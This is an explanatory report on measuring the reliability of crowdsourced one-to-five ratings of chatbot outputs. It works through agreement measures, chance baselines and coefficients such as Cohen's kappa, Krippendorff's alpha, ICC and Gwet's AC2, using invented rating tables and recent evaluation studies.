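# Reliability of Crowdsourced Five-Point Ratings of AI-Generated Content

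## What five-point ratings are and how crowds of raters are used

A five-point rating is a person's judgment of one thing on an ordered scale from 1 to 5. Academic researchers and organisations that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these ratings to learn how good a model's outputs are. Many find their raters on online platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. They sometimes use the ratings as a direct measure of quality, but often use them to check the accuracy of a cheaper automatic score.

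In a typical task, raters see a prompt, such as "How long can I keep cooked rice in the fridge?", and a model's answer, which says to keep it for three to four days in a sealed container and reheat it until it steams. They then answer the question "How helpful is this answer?" on a scale from 1 (not at all helpful) to 5 (extremely helpful). Three people might give this answer a 3, a 4 and a 5.

The answer, together with its prompt, is one *item*, and each person who scores it is a *rater*. A *crowdworker* is a rater whom a researcher recruits and pays per task through an online platform. The scale is *ordinal*, meaning that the scores have an order but the distances between them are unknown. A 5 is better than a 4, but the step from 4 to 5 may not cover as much helpfulness as the step from 2 to 3. Anyone who averages the three scores to get 4.0 assumes that the steps are equal. Researchers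 constantly make this assumption, and it usually does little harm.

People commonly call such a score a Likert rating, after the psychologist Rensis Likert. *Summated rating scale construction* (Spector, 1992) traces the technique to Likert's 1932 work on measuring attitudes. As the book's title suggests, the original idea was a sum. Strictly, a Likert scale adds up the responses to several related statements, such as "the answer is accurate" and "the answer is easy to follow". Eight statements, each scored from 1 to 5, would give a total between 8 and 40. One such statement on its own is a Likert item, where "item" means a single survey question, unlike elsewhere in this report. The distinction matters in practice because errors from a misread word or a moment's inattention partly cancel out across eight responses, but they fully affect a single five-point rating.

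### Agreement, reliability and validity

*Agreement* is the extent to which raters give the same scores, counting either only identical scores or, more loosely, scores within one point of each other. If two raters each give a 4 to all of the same fifty answers, their agreement is perfect, but their ratings contain no information about which answers are better.

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items. Suppose one rater scores four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another scores the same answers 2, 3, 4 and 5. They never give the same score, but if we set aside the constant one-point gap between them, all the remaining variation comes from differences between the answers. Their ratings are far more useful for ranking the answers than those of two raters who give every answer a 4.

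In *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, Hallgren (2012) explains the classical account of reliability, in which an observed score is a true score plus an error. If the two are unrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the observed scores, and reliability is the share of that total that comes from the true scores. A reliability of 0.80 therefore means that 80% of the observed variance reflects true differences and 20% reflects error. This makes reliability depend on the items as well as the raters. Hallgren gives the example of a study of therapists' empathy in which nearly all the therapists are highly trained and nearly all the scores are 4s and 5s. Reliability drops even though the raters work as well as before, because the true scores vary less. The same can happen with a strong language model whose answers are nearly all good. If the true variance falls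 from 0.6 to 0.15 while the error variance stays at 0.4, reliability falls from 0.60 to about 0.27.

*Validity* is whether the ratings measure what people take them to measure. Suppose raters score medical answers for accuracy but can't check the facts, and all of them reward a confident tone. Their scores may match closely and separate the items consistently, but they measure how confident the answers sound. Hallgren notes that with instruments in general, raters can produce very similar scores on a scale that doesn't measure what it was meant to.

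### Why people check automatic scores

A *proxy* is an automatic score that stands in for human judgment. Some proxies are text metrics such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences an output shares with a reference text. Others are reward models, which developers train to predict human judgments, or *judge models*, which are language models prompted to rate or compare outputs. A proxy can score a million outputs overnight for little money. But a high BLEU score shows only that an answer resembles the reference, so researchers still have to ask readers whether they find the answer helpful.

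In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evaluation methods in 3,334 papers on text generation from four language-research conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics. The use of judge models rose from under 1% of papers before 2023 to 46% in 2025, but only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly compared a judge model with human evaluation. In the comparisons that exist, judge models correlated moderately with human evaluation on overall quality, but the median correlation for fluency and coherence was around 0.4 or lower.

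### The four parts of a rating

Why did the rice answer get a 3, a 4 and a 5? A simple model, on which most of the later analysis rests, splits every rating into four parts:

**rating = item quality + rater severity + that rater's taste for that item + momentary error**

*Item quality* is the average score the answer would get across the whole population of raters one might have recruited and all the occasions on which they might have rated it. If everyone in that population overrates long answers, the item quality term includes that shared error, and collecting more ratings from the same population will not reveal it.

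*Severity* is a rater's tendency to score all items higher or lower than other raters do. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* gives an example in which one person scores three images 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 5, 6 and 7. Both people rank the images in the same order, but the second scores each image four points higher.

*Taste* is specific to a pairing of rater and item. A rater who likes short answers may score the rice answer above their own usual level, and a rater who wanted an explanation of the food-poisoning risk may score it below. Taste is stable, so both raters should show the same leanings if asked again next week. *Momentary error* is whatever would not recur, such as a slip of the mouse, a skipped sentence, or an arbitrary choice between 3 and 4.

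The three scores might break down as follows, using invented numbers. A negative severity figure here means a harsh rater, although some technical literature uses the opposite sign.

| Rater | Item quality | Severity | Taste | Momentary error | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.2 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 3 |
| Second | 4.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 | +0.2 | 4 |
| Third | 4.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.1 | 5 |

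The researcher sees only the last column. Its average, 4.0, is close to the item quality of 4.2 because the other parts partly cancel, though they might have cancelled less with different raters. The three scores don't show whether the first rater is harsh in general or merely disliked this answer. To measure that rater's severity, the researcher needs their scores on other items. To separate the rater's taste from momentary error, the researcher also needs them to score the same item twice.

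Most studies never ask a rater to score the same item twice. *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models* gives the standard equation for a design in which every rater scores every item once. The equation's only terms are an overall mean, an item effect, a rater effect and an error. Raters' differing tastes for particular items are therefore mixed into the error term, where they can't be distinguished from careless rating.

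In the first experiment of *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* (Lavan and Sutherland, 2024), online participants heard 84 recorded voices twice each, in random order, and rated them each time from 1 to 9 on one characteristic, with about 30 people per characteristic. Ratings of gender, age and health depended more on judgments that listeners shared than on personal taste. For attractiveness, dominance, competence, trustworthiness and friendliness, the two contributed about equally. These proportions may not carry over to chatbot answers, which are very different from voices. Still, it seems likely that ratings of whether an answer contains an error behave more like ratings of age, and ratings of how helpful it is more like ratings of friendliness. Personal taste also affects judgments of written work, and *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method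 for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* cites research on individual preferences in technical writing and peer reviews.

The method has two difficulties. The first is that a rater may remember the first score and repeat it, which would make momentary error look too small. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* tested for this with repeated ratings of images and found that memory contributed little. The second, which has no clear solution, is that a rater whose scores are all high may use the scale generously or may really like all the items. *Warm, lively, rough?*, a study of responses to artworks, describes one index of private taste that excludes such differences in overall level and another that includes them, without strongly favouring either. Lavan and Sutherland cautiously counted only the rater-by-item part as taste.

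The ideas behind this split are much older than language models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) recounts that researchers in educational measurement had documented severity and other rater effects in essay marking by 1980. The field has two established methods for dealing with these effects. Generalizability theory divides the variance of scores among raters, tasks and occasions. Many-facet Rasch models estimate each rater's severity separately from the examinee's ability and the task's difficulty. Rasch models also don't assume that the steps between scores are equal. In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), each step from one score to the next has its own difficulty, and the probability of the higher score also depends on the rater's severity and bias toward a particular subject. Researchers now apply the same tools to language models. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimates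 how severely they rate hate speech, with an extra term for survey questions on which a model is harsher or milder than its general severity would predict.

### How researchers use human raters now

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent survey. The team started with 9,172 papers from the main computational-linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025 and used keyword searches to narrow them to 8,408. A majority vote of three language models then selected 3,620 papers on long-form generation (summaries, dialogue, stories and other free text, but not translation or code). Of these, 1,891 appeared to use human evaluation. The team sampled 356 of the 2024 and 2025 papers in that group to read by hand and excluded 72 that did not qualify, leaving 284.

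Five people coded these papers with a list of 37 questions, 20 of them about details another team would need to repeat the study. Each coder trained for three weeks and then worked alone on a separate batch, so most papers had a single reader, although one lead author rechecked 105 of them. The coding was lenient in that any mention of a detail earned credit. If a paper described several human evaluations, only the first counted.

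Mei and colleagues count Likert scales, which they define as scales with worded options, in 22% of the papers and purely numeric scales in 21%. Both groups include scales of other lengths, so neither figure is a count of five-point ratings. Yes-or-no judgments (26%) and choices between two outputs (22%) are about as common as each type of scale.

Among papers that give the number of raters, the median is three, and three is also the most frequent choice, at 32%. This is the number of people in the whole study. Three raters may have split the items among themselves, in which case each score carries one person's severity and taste in full. The number of outputs that people rated ranges from 10 to 23,040, with a median of 170. No paper used a power analysis, the calculation made beforehand of how many ratings a study needs to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. Other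 basics are often missing too:

| Detail | Share of the 284 papers |
|---|---|
| Number of outputs rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions to raters | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Any procedure to ensure rating quality | 22% |
| Filtering of ratings, such as attention checks | 6% |

Some studies may have screened for careless raters without reporting it, but a reader of the typical paper cannot tell whether they did.

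Crowdsourcing fell from 46.7% of human annotation tasks in 2018–2021 to 25.0% in 2022–2025, according to *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). The share that went to other recruits, such as students, experts and hired assistants, rose from 32.2% to 53.1%. Ratings on an ordered or numeric scale held steady at about 29% of tasks. The paper used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 tasks from conference papers, including both tasks that build datasets and tasks that evaluate models.

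*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) is a well-documented crowd study. It used 428 raters, hired through Prolific at 16 dollars an hour. Each had completed more than 1,000 earlier tasks with an approval rate above 90%. All were native English speakers in the United States with a degree and a job, and all used chatbots regularly. Three raters judged each pair of outputs, and the majority decided. They chose between two interfaces instead of scoring each from 1 to 5, but recruitment for five-point ratings would look the same. In the four-part model, quality here means quality to people with this background.

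The share of papers that use human evaluation has fallen. The counts in Mei and colleagues' filtered set imply that 61% of long-form generation papers used it in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The number of papers using it rose over those years, from 446 to 573 to 872, but the total number of long-form generation papers grew faster. The language-model filter behind these counts wrongly admitted about a fifth of the papers sampled for hand-coding, so the decline is more certain than the exact percentages. Yang and colleagues found a smaller decline in a different set of papers, from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025.

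The evidence that judge models are replacing human raters is mixed. Yang and colleagues found that, with year, task and conference held constant, papers with a judge model were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one. Part of the reason may be that researchers now also use human ratings to check the judge model. Mei and colleagues describe this use as rising, but in their figures the share of EMNLP conference papers in which people and a judge model evaluated the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. Of the 433 papers in which Yang and colleagues found both kinds of evaluation, 179 reported no comparison between them, although about three quarters of those 179 had measured at least one quality both ways and could have made one.

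## Exact agreement and within-one agreement

The simplest check on a set of ratings is to count how often the raters agree. Among all pairs of ratings given to the same item, *exact agreement* is the share that are identical, and *within-one agreement* is the share that differ by at most one point. Suppose two raters score ten answers. They give the same score to four answers, scores one point apart to another four, and scores at least two points apart to the last two. Their exact agreement is 40% and their within-one agreement is 80%.

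With three raters, a researcher can calculate agreement over pairs of ratings or over whole items. The rice answer received a 3, a 4 and a 5. Two of the three pairs of ratings are within one point, so its pairwise within-one agreement is 67%. If the researcher instead requires all three ratings to be within one point of each other, the answer does not count as agreement, because 3 and 5 are two points apart.

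Agreement figures can differ a lot depending on whether judges are compared in pairs or all at once. Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, give invented ratings in which three judges score ten counsellors for empathy on a nine-point scale but use only scores from 3 to 5. When the judges are compared in pairs, exact agreement is 30% and within-one agreement is 90%. When all three are compared at once, they agree exactly on one counsellor (10%) and fall within one point of each other on seven (70%).

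The all-at-once figure also tends to drop as a study adds raters, since each new rater might disagree with the others. The pairwise figure doesn't tend to drop, so it is easier to compare across studies. When items have different numbers of raters, though, pooling all the pairs gives more weight to items with more raters. An item with five raters has ten pairs and an item with three raters has three, so the first gets more than three times the weight. Averaging within each item first avoids this.

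### Where the measures come from

Tinsley and Weiss describe a 1972 method by Lawlis and Lu that lets an investigator define agreement as identical ratings, ratings within one point or ratings within two. Essay scorers use the same idea under the names "exact" and "adjacent" agreement. *Automated Scoring Using A Hybrid Feature Identification Technique* (1998) presents e-rater, an essay-scoring program, and counts its score as agreeing with a human rater's if the two are identical or one point apart. The paper took this rule from the standard for comparing two human raters.

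*Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (Perelman, 2024) explains that essay tests usually add two readers' scores together if the scores are identical or adjacent. If they are further apart, one or two supervisors reread the essay and settle the score. A one-point tolerance is reasonable in that setting because the supervisors resolve larger disagreements. Studies of AI-generated text have adopted the same tolerance, generally without this review step.

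Some sources include identical scores in "adjacent agreement" and others leave them out, so a figure such as "31% adjacent agreement" is ambiguous without a definition. The scoring statistics for MTEL, the Massachusetts licensing tests for teachers, leave them out. For one essay question, they report a "percent agreement" of 98.7%, made up of 67.4% exact and 31.3% adjacent.

### Chance baselines

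The *chance baseline* is how often raters would agree if they kept their overall distribution of scores but ignored the items. If two raters each use all five scores equally often, for example, 25 pairs of scores are equally likely. Five of these pairs are identical and eight differ by one point (1 and 2, 2 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on). The chance baseline is therefore 5/25, or 20%, for exact agreement and 13/25, or 52%, for within-one agreement.

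On a scale with *k* points, the same count gives 1/*k* for exact agreement and (3*k* − 2)/*k*² for within-one agreement. The within-one baseline is 28% on a ten-point scale but 62.5% on a four-point scale. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, warns that nearly all the points on a 1-to-4 scale are adjacent, so within-one agreement below 90% would be surprising. He adds that within-one agreement is almost always lower at the ends of a scale than in the middle. This is partly because, on a five-point scale, a random second score lands within one point of a 3 in three cases out of five, but within one point of a 1 or a 5 in only two.

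If three raters each choose one of the five scores at random, there are 125 equally likely combinations. All three scores are identical in five of these, or 4%. For the scores to fall within one point of each other, they must all come from one of the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 or 4–5. Each pair allows eight combinations, which makes 32, but this counts "all 2s", "all 3s" and "all 4s" twice. That leaves 29 out of 125, or 23.2%.

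Ratings of a good model's answers are unlikely to spread so evenly. If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the shares of each score, and both raters have the same shares, the baselines for two raters are:

**exact = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + *p*₄² + *p*₅²**

**within one = exact + 2(*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₃*p*₄ + *p*₄*p*₅)**

Suppose two raters score independently, and each gives 2% 1s, 5% 2s, 13% 3s, 40% 4s and 40% 5s. Squaring each share and adding the results shows that they would agree exactly 34% of the time by chance. They would differ by one point another 44% of the time, which is twice the sum of the products of neighbouring shares, so their within-one agreement would be 78%. If the raters' distributions differ, each product uses one share from each rater.

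| Baseline | All scores equally common | Shares of 2, 5, 13, 40 and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, exact | 20% | 34% |
| Two raters, within one | 52% | 78% |
| Three raters, all identical | 4% | 13% |
| Three raters, all within one | 23% | 60% |

A rater who gives every item a 4 without reading it does even better. If a colleague's scores follow these shares, the two will agree within one point whenever the colleague gives a 3, 4 or 5, which is 93% of the time.

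Tinsley and Weiss recognised that the equal-scores baseline is only a lower limit on chance agreement, because raters often avoid parts of the scale. In their invented example, three judges rate counsellors on a nine-point scale, and all three fall within one point of each other 70% of the time. If all nine scores were equally likely, this would happen by chance about 8% of the time. But these judges only used 3, 4 and 5. If each judge's scores were shuffled at random among the counsellors, all three would fall within one point about 75% of the time, slightly more than the observed 70%.

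The baseline also shifts when the items change but the raters stay the same. In the earlier example, reliability falls from 0.60 to 0.27 because nearly all of a model's answers are good. The table below shows roughly how agreement changes in that case, assuming that quality and error both follow a bell curve and that raters round to the nearest whole score. The calculation leaves out the effect of the ends of the scale.

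| | Answers vary a lot | Answers are much alike |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Exact agreement | 40% | 40% |
| Exact baseline | 27% | 35% |
| Within-one agreement | 89% | 89% |
| Within-one baseline | 70% | 83% |

Both agreement figures stay the same, even though the ratings have become much less useful for telling the answers apart. Only the gap between these figures and the baseline shrinks, so a team that tracks within-one agreement across model versions could easily miss the problem.

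### Published figures for AI-generated text

Two recent studies report within-one agreement on a five-point scale, and neither used crowdworkers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asked people to rate the similarity, not the quality, of two chatbot responses to the same question, from 1 (as different as two answers could be) to 5 (nearly identical). The raters were eight fluent English speakers recruited by email from a university community. They first judged overall similarity and, a day later, judged similarity in meaning and in form separately. Three people rated each of 90 response pairs, which gives 270 comparisons between raters for each kind of similarity.

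Each rater also saw three items a second time, with the two responses in reverse order and at least 12 other items in between. The alpha in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

| Question | Within-one agreement | Alpha | Same score on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 84.1% | 0.606 | 18 of 24 |
| Overall similarity | 78.1% | 0.373 | 16 of 24 |
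| Meaning | 81.5% | 0.329 | 19 of 24 |

Raters agreed most on form by both measures. They agreed more on meaning than on overall similarity by within-one agreement (81.5% versus 78.1%), but less by alpha. One possible reason is that the meaning scores were more bunched together, which would raise the agreement expected by chance and so lower alpha. The reversal may also be due to chance, since the gap in within-one agreement is nine pairs of ratings out of 270.

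The within-one agreement expected by chance depends on how the raters used the scale. If they used all five scores equally often, it would be 52%. If they gave 10% 1s, 25% 2s, 30% 3s, 25% 4s and 10% 5s, it would be 64%. In the second case, the raters' 78% agreement on overall similarity is only 14 points better than chance.

When raters scored the same item twice, all 72 second scores were within one point of the first, whereas two different people were more than one point apart on 16% to 22% of comparisons. In the four-part model, this suggests that disagreement between raters comes partly from stable differences in severity or taste, not just momentary error. But there were only 24 repeats per question, and some raters may have remembered their first score.

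In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025), two of the paper's authors rated the quality of 300 texts from 1 to 5 without knowing where each text came from. The texts were continuations of 50 encyclopedia and news passages, with one continuation of each passage by a human writer and five by a language model under different settings. The two raters' scores were within one point of each other on 82.7% of the texts and differed by 0.82 points on average. The rank correlation between their scores, which measures how similarly they ordered the texts, was a moderate 0.518.

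The paper does not report exact agreement, but these figures imply a minimum. The 17.3% of texts with a gap of two points or more contribute at least 0.346 points to the average gap of 0.82. One-point gaps therefore contribute at most 0.474 points, which means at most 47.4% of texts had one. The remaining texts, at least 35% of the total, had identical scores.

The chance level can be estimated from the paper's linearly weighted kappa, a chance-corrected coefficient, which is 0.324. This coefficient equals one minus the ratio of the observed average gap to the average gap expected by chance, so the chance gap must be about 1.21 points. The hump-shaped distribution above gives a similar chance gap, 1.27 points, and a within-one baseline of 64%. If the two authors' scores were distributed similarly, their 82.7% within-one agreement is clearly better than chance but leaves a good deal of disagreement,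 which fits the moderate correlation.

An older study, *The Next Chapter* (Xie, Cohn and Lau, 2023), did use crowdworkers. It compared stories by GPT-3, a 2020 language model, with stories by smaller models and by people. Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk scored each of 320 stories from 1 to 5 on fluency, coherence, relevance to the title, common sense and interest. Workers first had to pass a trial task, and only ten of 100 people did. All three workers chose the same score 12% to 33% of the time, depending on the quality being rated and the kind of story. If they had chosen at random, with each score equally likely, all three would have agreed about 4% of the time.

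Xie and colleagues then repeated the exercise with 15 university volunteers and new stories. For the fluency of the shortest stories, the three volunteers rating each story all gave the same score 39% of the time, compared with 17% for crowdworkers. Yet the correlation between each person's score and the average of the other two was lower among the volunteers, at 0.42 against 0.64. The team found that the volunteers had mostly chosen 4 or 5. Their fluency scores for these stories averaged about 4.4. Three people who used only 4s and 5s in the proportions that give this average would all agree by chance about 26% of the time, so 39% is only a modest improvement on chance.

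### How much a one-point difference matters

Supporters of within-one agreement can argue that neighbouring scores often mean the same thing. Perelman points out that essay quality is continuous, even though readers have to give whole numbers. If an essay's true score is 3.4, two readers who give it a 3 and a 4 average 3.5, which is closer to the true score than the average of two readers who both give it a 3. Exact agreement would count only the second pair as a success.

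The repeated ratings in Qiu and colleagues support this argument. When the same person rated an item again within a session, their score changed by one point in 19 of 72 cases. If people's own scores vary this much, it seems unreasonable to treat every one-point difference between two people as a real disagreement.

Still, a one-point difference can matter, depending on what the scores mean. On the scale that Garces Arias and colleagues used, a 3 means the text communicates its message effectively, and a 2 means it has significant problems that affect comprehension. A developer deciding whether to release a model would want to know which score was right.

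The difficulty is greater when ratings are used to compare systems. Crowdworkers in Xie and colleagues' study scored the fluency of short stories from seven sources, including human writers. The worst source averaged 3.55 and the best 4.40, a gap of 0.85 points, which is smaller than the one-point tolerance.

Neither exact agreement nor within-one agreement can distinguish a harmless difference in severity from a reversal of the ranking. In an invented example, two raters score the same 50 answers from system A and 50 from system B. The first gives every A answer a 4 and every B answer a 5, and the second does the reverse. Their within-one agreement is 100%, although they disagree about which system is better. Their exact agreement is 0%, which suggests a problem, but both figures would be the same if one rater had scored every answer one point lower than the other.

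This objection is limited because a system's score is an average of many ratings, and averaging removes much of their random error. In Xie and colleagues' study, each source's average for the short stories came from 60 ratings. A half-point difference between GPT-3 and several other models was statistically significant, even though all three workers chose the same fluency score for only 17% of stories. A study can detect a half-point difference despite frequent one-point disagreements if the errors are random and the sample is large enough, but high within-one agreement is not evidence that it can.

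Within-one agreement can also be so high that it leaves little room to show improvement. In *Automated Scoring Using A Hybrid Feature Identification Technique*, e-rater's scores were within one point of human raters' scores on 87% to 94% of essays. Raczynski (2014) compared two ways of training essay raters and found that over 99% of the raters' scores were within one point of the experts' scores. This left little room for either method to look better, so the study used exact matches instead. Within-one agreement is most useful for catching gross problems. If two raters are often two or more points apart, they may have understood the question differently, and the items where this happens are the ones to look at first.

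### What to report with the figures

Any report should give exact agreement alongside within-one agreement, as Tinsley and Weiss recommended in 1975, so that readers can see how far a conclusion depends on the looser definition. Tinsley and Weiss also advised researchers to choose the definition before collecting the data.

The most useful addition is the full table of rating pairs. NCES's *Writing Interrater Agreement* describes such a table for the US national writing assessment, with first readings in the rows, second readings in the columns, and a count and percentage in every cell. The table below uses the same layout, with counts only, for two invented raters who score 200 answers.

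| First rater ↓ / Second rater → | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 26 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 42 | 18 | 80 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 34 | 36 | 80 |
| **Total** | 6 | 16 | 38 | 84 | 56 | 200 |

The diagonal shows that 95 of the 200 score pairs are identical, so exact agreement is 47.5%. Adding the cells next to the diagonal brings the count to 180, so within-one agreement is 90%. The row and column totals give the two score distributions, and multiplying the corresponding proportions for each cell gives the agreement expected by chance, which is 31% for exact agreement and 74% for within-one agreement.

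The two percentages don't show that the second rater is harsher, or that the raters agree poorly about bad answers. In the table, the first rater gave the higher score on 72 answers and the second on only 33. At least one of them gave a 1 or a 2 to 27 answers, but both did so for only nine. This poor agreement about bad answers matters more than the 90% to a developer who wants to find a model's failures.

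With more than two raters, a study can pool the pairs of raters into one table, but this may hide one unusual rater. Stemler recommends reporting the lowest, highest and median agreement across all pairs.

Some rating software prints the expected percentage of identical ratings next to the observed percentage, as the Winsteps manual page *Table 7 Agreement Statistics* describes. The expected percentage is a more helpful benchmark than a fixed target because chance agreement depends on the scale. In example rules from ETS, an American testing organisation, a sample response needs review if exact agreement on its score is below 60% on a five-point scale, 70% on a three-point scale or 80% on a two-point scale.

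The baseline also depends on how a study selects its items. Picking equal numbers of answers from each score level gives a flatter distribution, and so a lower baseline, than sampling answers as they come. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) discusses this problem for essays that a testing programme scores a second time. These samples are often balanced by score, so analysing the resulting table as if it came from simple random sampling is a mistake.

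Agreement is an estimate and should be reported with an interval. For the 200 invented answers, the 95% interval is about 85% to 93% for within-one agreement and 41% to 54% for exact agreement. The calculation is harder with three raters per item, because the three pairs of ratings from one item are not independent. Treating Qiu and colleagues' 270 pairs as independent gives a margin of about 5 percentage points around the 78.1% for overall similarity, while counting only the 90 items gives about 9. A common solution is the bootstrap. The researcher draws 90 items at random from the original 90, allowing repeats and keeping each item's ratings together, and recalculates the agreement. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. This interval covers uncertainty from the choice of items but not from the choice of raters, and with only eight raters, a different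 eight might have changed the figure more.

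## Agreement corrected for chance, and why the coefficients conflict

A chance-corrected coefficient combines the observed agreement and the chance baseline in one number:

**coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

A chance-corrected coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative for agreement below it. The common coefficients differ in what they count as agreement and in how they estimate chance agreement. For the two invented raters who scored 200 answers in the table of rating pairs above, the coefficients range from 0.24 to 0.84.

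### Cohen's kappa and its weighted forms

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, counts only identical scores as agreement and estimates chance agreement from each rater's own distribution of scores. The two invented raters agree exactly on 47.5% of the answers and would agree on 30.9% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.475 − 0.309) / (1 − 0.309), or 0.24, so their agreement is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

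Kappa takes no account of the order of the scores. As *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out, it treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5, which makes little sense for ratings of helpfulness or safety. Cohen's weighted kappa, from 1968, gives each pair of scores a penalty that grows with the gap between them:

**weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)**

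With *linear* weights, the penalty is the gap in points. The invented raters are 0.64 points apart on average and would be 1.05 points apart by chance, so linearly weighted kappa is 0.39. With *quadratic* weights, the penalty is the square of the gap, so a four-point gap counts as much as sixteen one-point gaps. The average squared gap is 0.90, against 2.01 by chance, which gives a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.55.

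The coefficient rises with each change because most of these raters' disagreements are by one point, and those count for less as the penalty on large gaps gets heavier. The data don't determine which weights are right. If a study reports "weighted kappa" without naming the weights, readers have to guess which it used.

### Coefficients for many raters and missing ratings

Cohen's coefficients compare two raters who scored the same items. In a crowd study, dozens of workers may each rate a handful of items, and some items may get fewer ratings than planned. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these measures, lists Fleiss' kappa as an extension to more than two raters. But Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the scores and needs the same number of ratings for every item.

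*Krippendorff's alpha* accepts any number of raters and copes with missing ratings, as long as the items it uses have at least two ratings each. It equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement:

**alpha = 1 − (disagreement within items / disagreement among all ratings in the study)**

In the ordinal version, the distance between two scores is half the number of ratings at each of them, plus all the ratings at any scores in between, squared. The invented raters gave 164 4s and 136 5s, so the distance from 4 to 5 is 150 before squaring. They gave only ten 1s and 26 2s, so the distance from 1 to 2 is 18. This method avoids assuming that all steps are equal, but it counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 about 69 times as heavily as one between 1 and 2. A team looking for a model's rare failures may want disagreements at the low end to count more. For the 200 answers, ordinal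 alpha is 0.47.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) for a single rating estimates reliability directly. In the four-part model of a rating, it is:

**ICC = item quality variance / (item quality + severity + taste + momentary error variances)**

The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats the scores as numbers with equal steps between them. James describes three versions for a single rating. ICC(1,1) suits studies in which each item has its own random set of raters, as in much crowdsourcing. ICC(2,1) is for studies in which the same raters, sampled from a larger group, score every item. ICC(3,1) measures consistency among fixed raters and ignores differences in severity, so a rater who is always one point harsher does not lower it. For the 200 answers, the three values are 0.54, 0.55 and 0.57, which are close because the raters' average scores differ by only 0.27 points.

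Papers sometimes confuse these versions. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026), in which three people rated items on a six-point scale, describes its ICC of 0.84 as a measure of "absolute consistency". But it gives the formula for ICC(3,1), whose value would not change if one of the three had scored every item a point lower.

*Gwet's AC2*, named after the statistician Kilem Gwet, gives partial credit for near agreement. With quadratic weights on a five-point scale, two identical scores earn a credit of 1, scores one point apart earn 15/16, and a 1 against a 5 earns nothing. AC2 then puts the average credit into the general formula at the start of this section, with its own estimate of chance:

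**chance credit = *T* / (*k*(*k* − 1)) × (1 − *p*₁² − *p*₂² − *p*₃² − *p*₄² − *p*₅²)**

Here *k* is the number of points on the scale, *T* is the sum of the credits over all 25 possible pairs of scores (18.75 with quadratic weights), and *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the proportions of the two raters' combined ratings at each score. When the scores bunch together, AC2's estimate of chance credit falls, whereas kappa's rises. Gwet reasoned that raters guess on only some items, and that bunched scores are a sign of little guessing. For the 200 answers, the observed credit is 0.94. The estimated chance credit is 0.64 for AC2 and 0.87 for quadratic kappa, which gives coefficients of 0.84 and 0.55 respectively.

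| Coefficient | Value for the 200 answers | More than two raters | Missing ratings | Uses the order of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.24 | No | No | No |
| Linearly weighted kappa | 0.39 | No | No | Yes |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.55 | No | No | Yes |
| Krippendorff's ordinal alpha | 0.47 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.55 | Yes | With a suitable statistical model | Yes, as numbers |
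| AC2, quadratic weights | 0.84 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some studies instead use the *within-group agreement index*, r_wg, which is calculated separately for each item as one minus the ratio of the variance of its ratings to the variance expected from raters who do not agree at all. If such raters would choose all five scores equally often, the expected variance is 2. A variant divides by the largest possible variance, 4, which occurs when half the raters give a 1 and half give a 5. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (Alam, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used this variant for 8,617 generated texts, each rated on a five-point scale by two people, and reported an overall value of 0.84.

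This figure is less impressive than it looks because the average score was 4.33 and the index doesn't adjust for how the raters used the scale. Two raters who ignored the items and gave 4s and 5s 80% of the time, as in the earlier skewed example of chance agreement, would reach at least 0.78.

### Agreement and correlation

Suppose one rater gives four answers 5, 4, 3 and 2, and another rates each answer one point lower. Their exact agreement is 0%, their within-one agreement is 100% and the correlation between their scores is 1. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a constant gap doesn't affect it.

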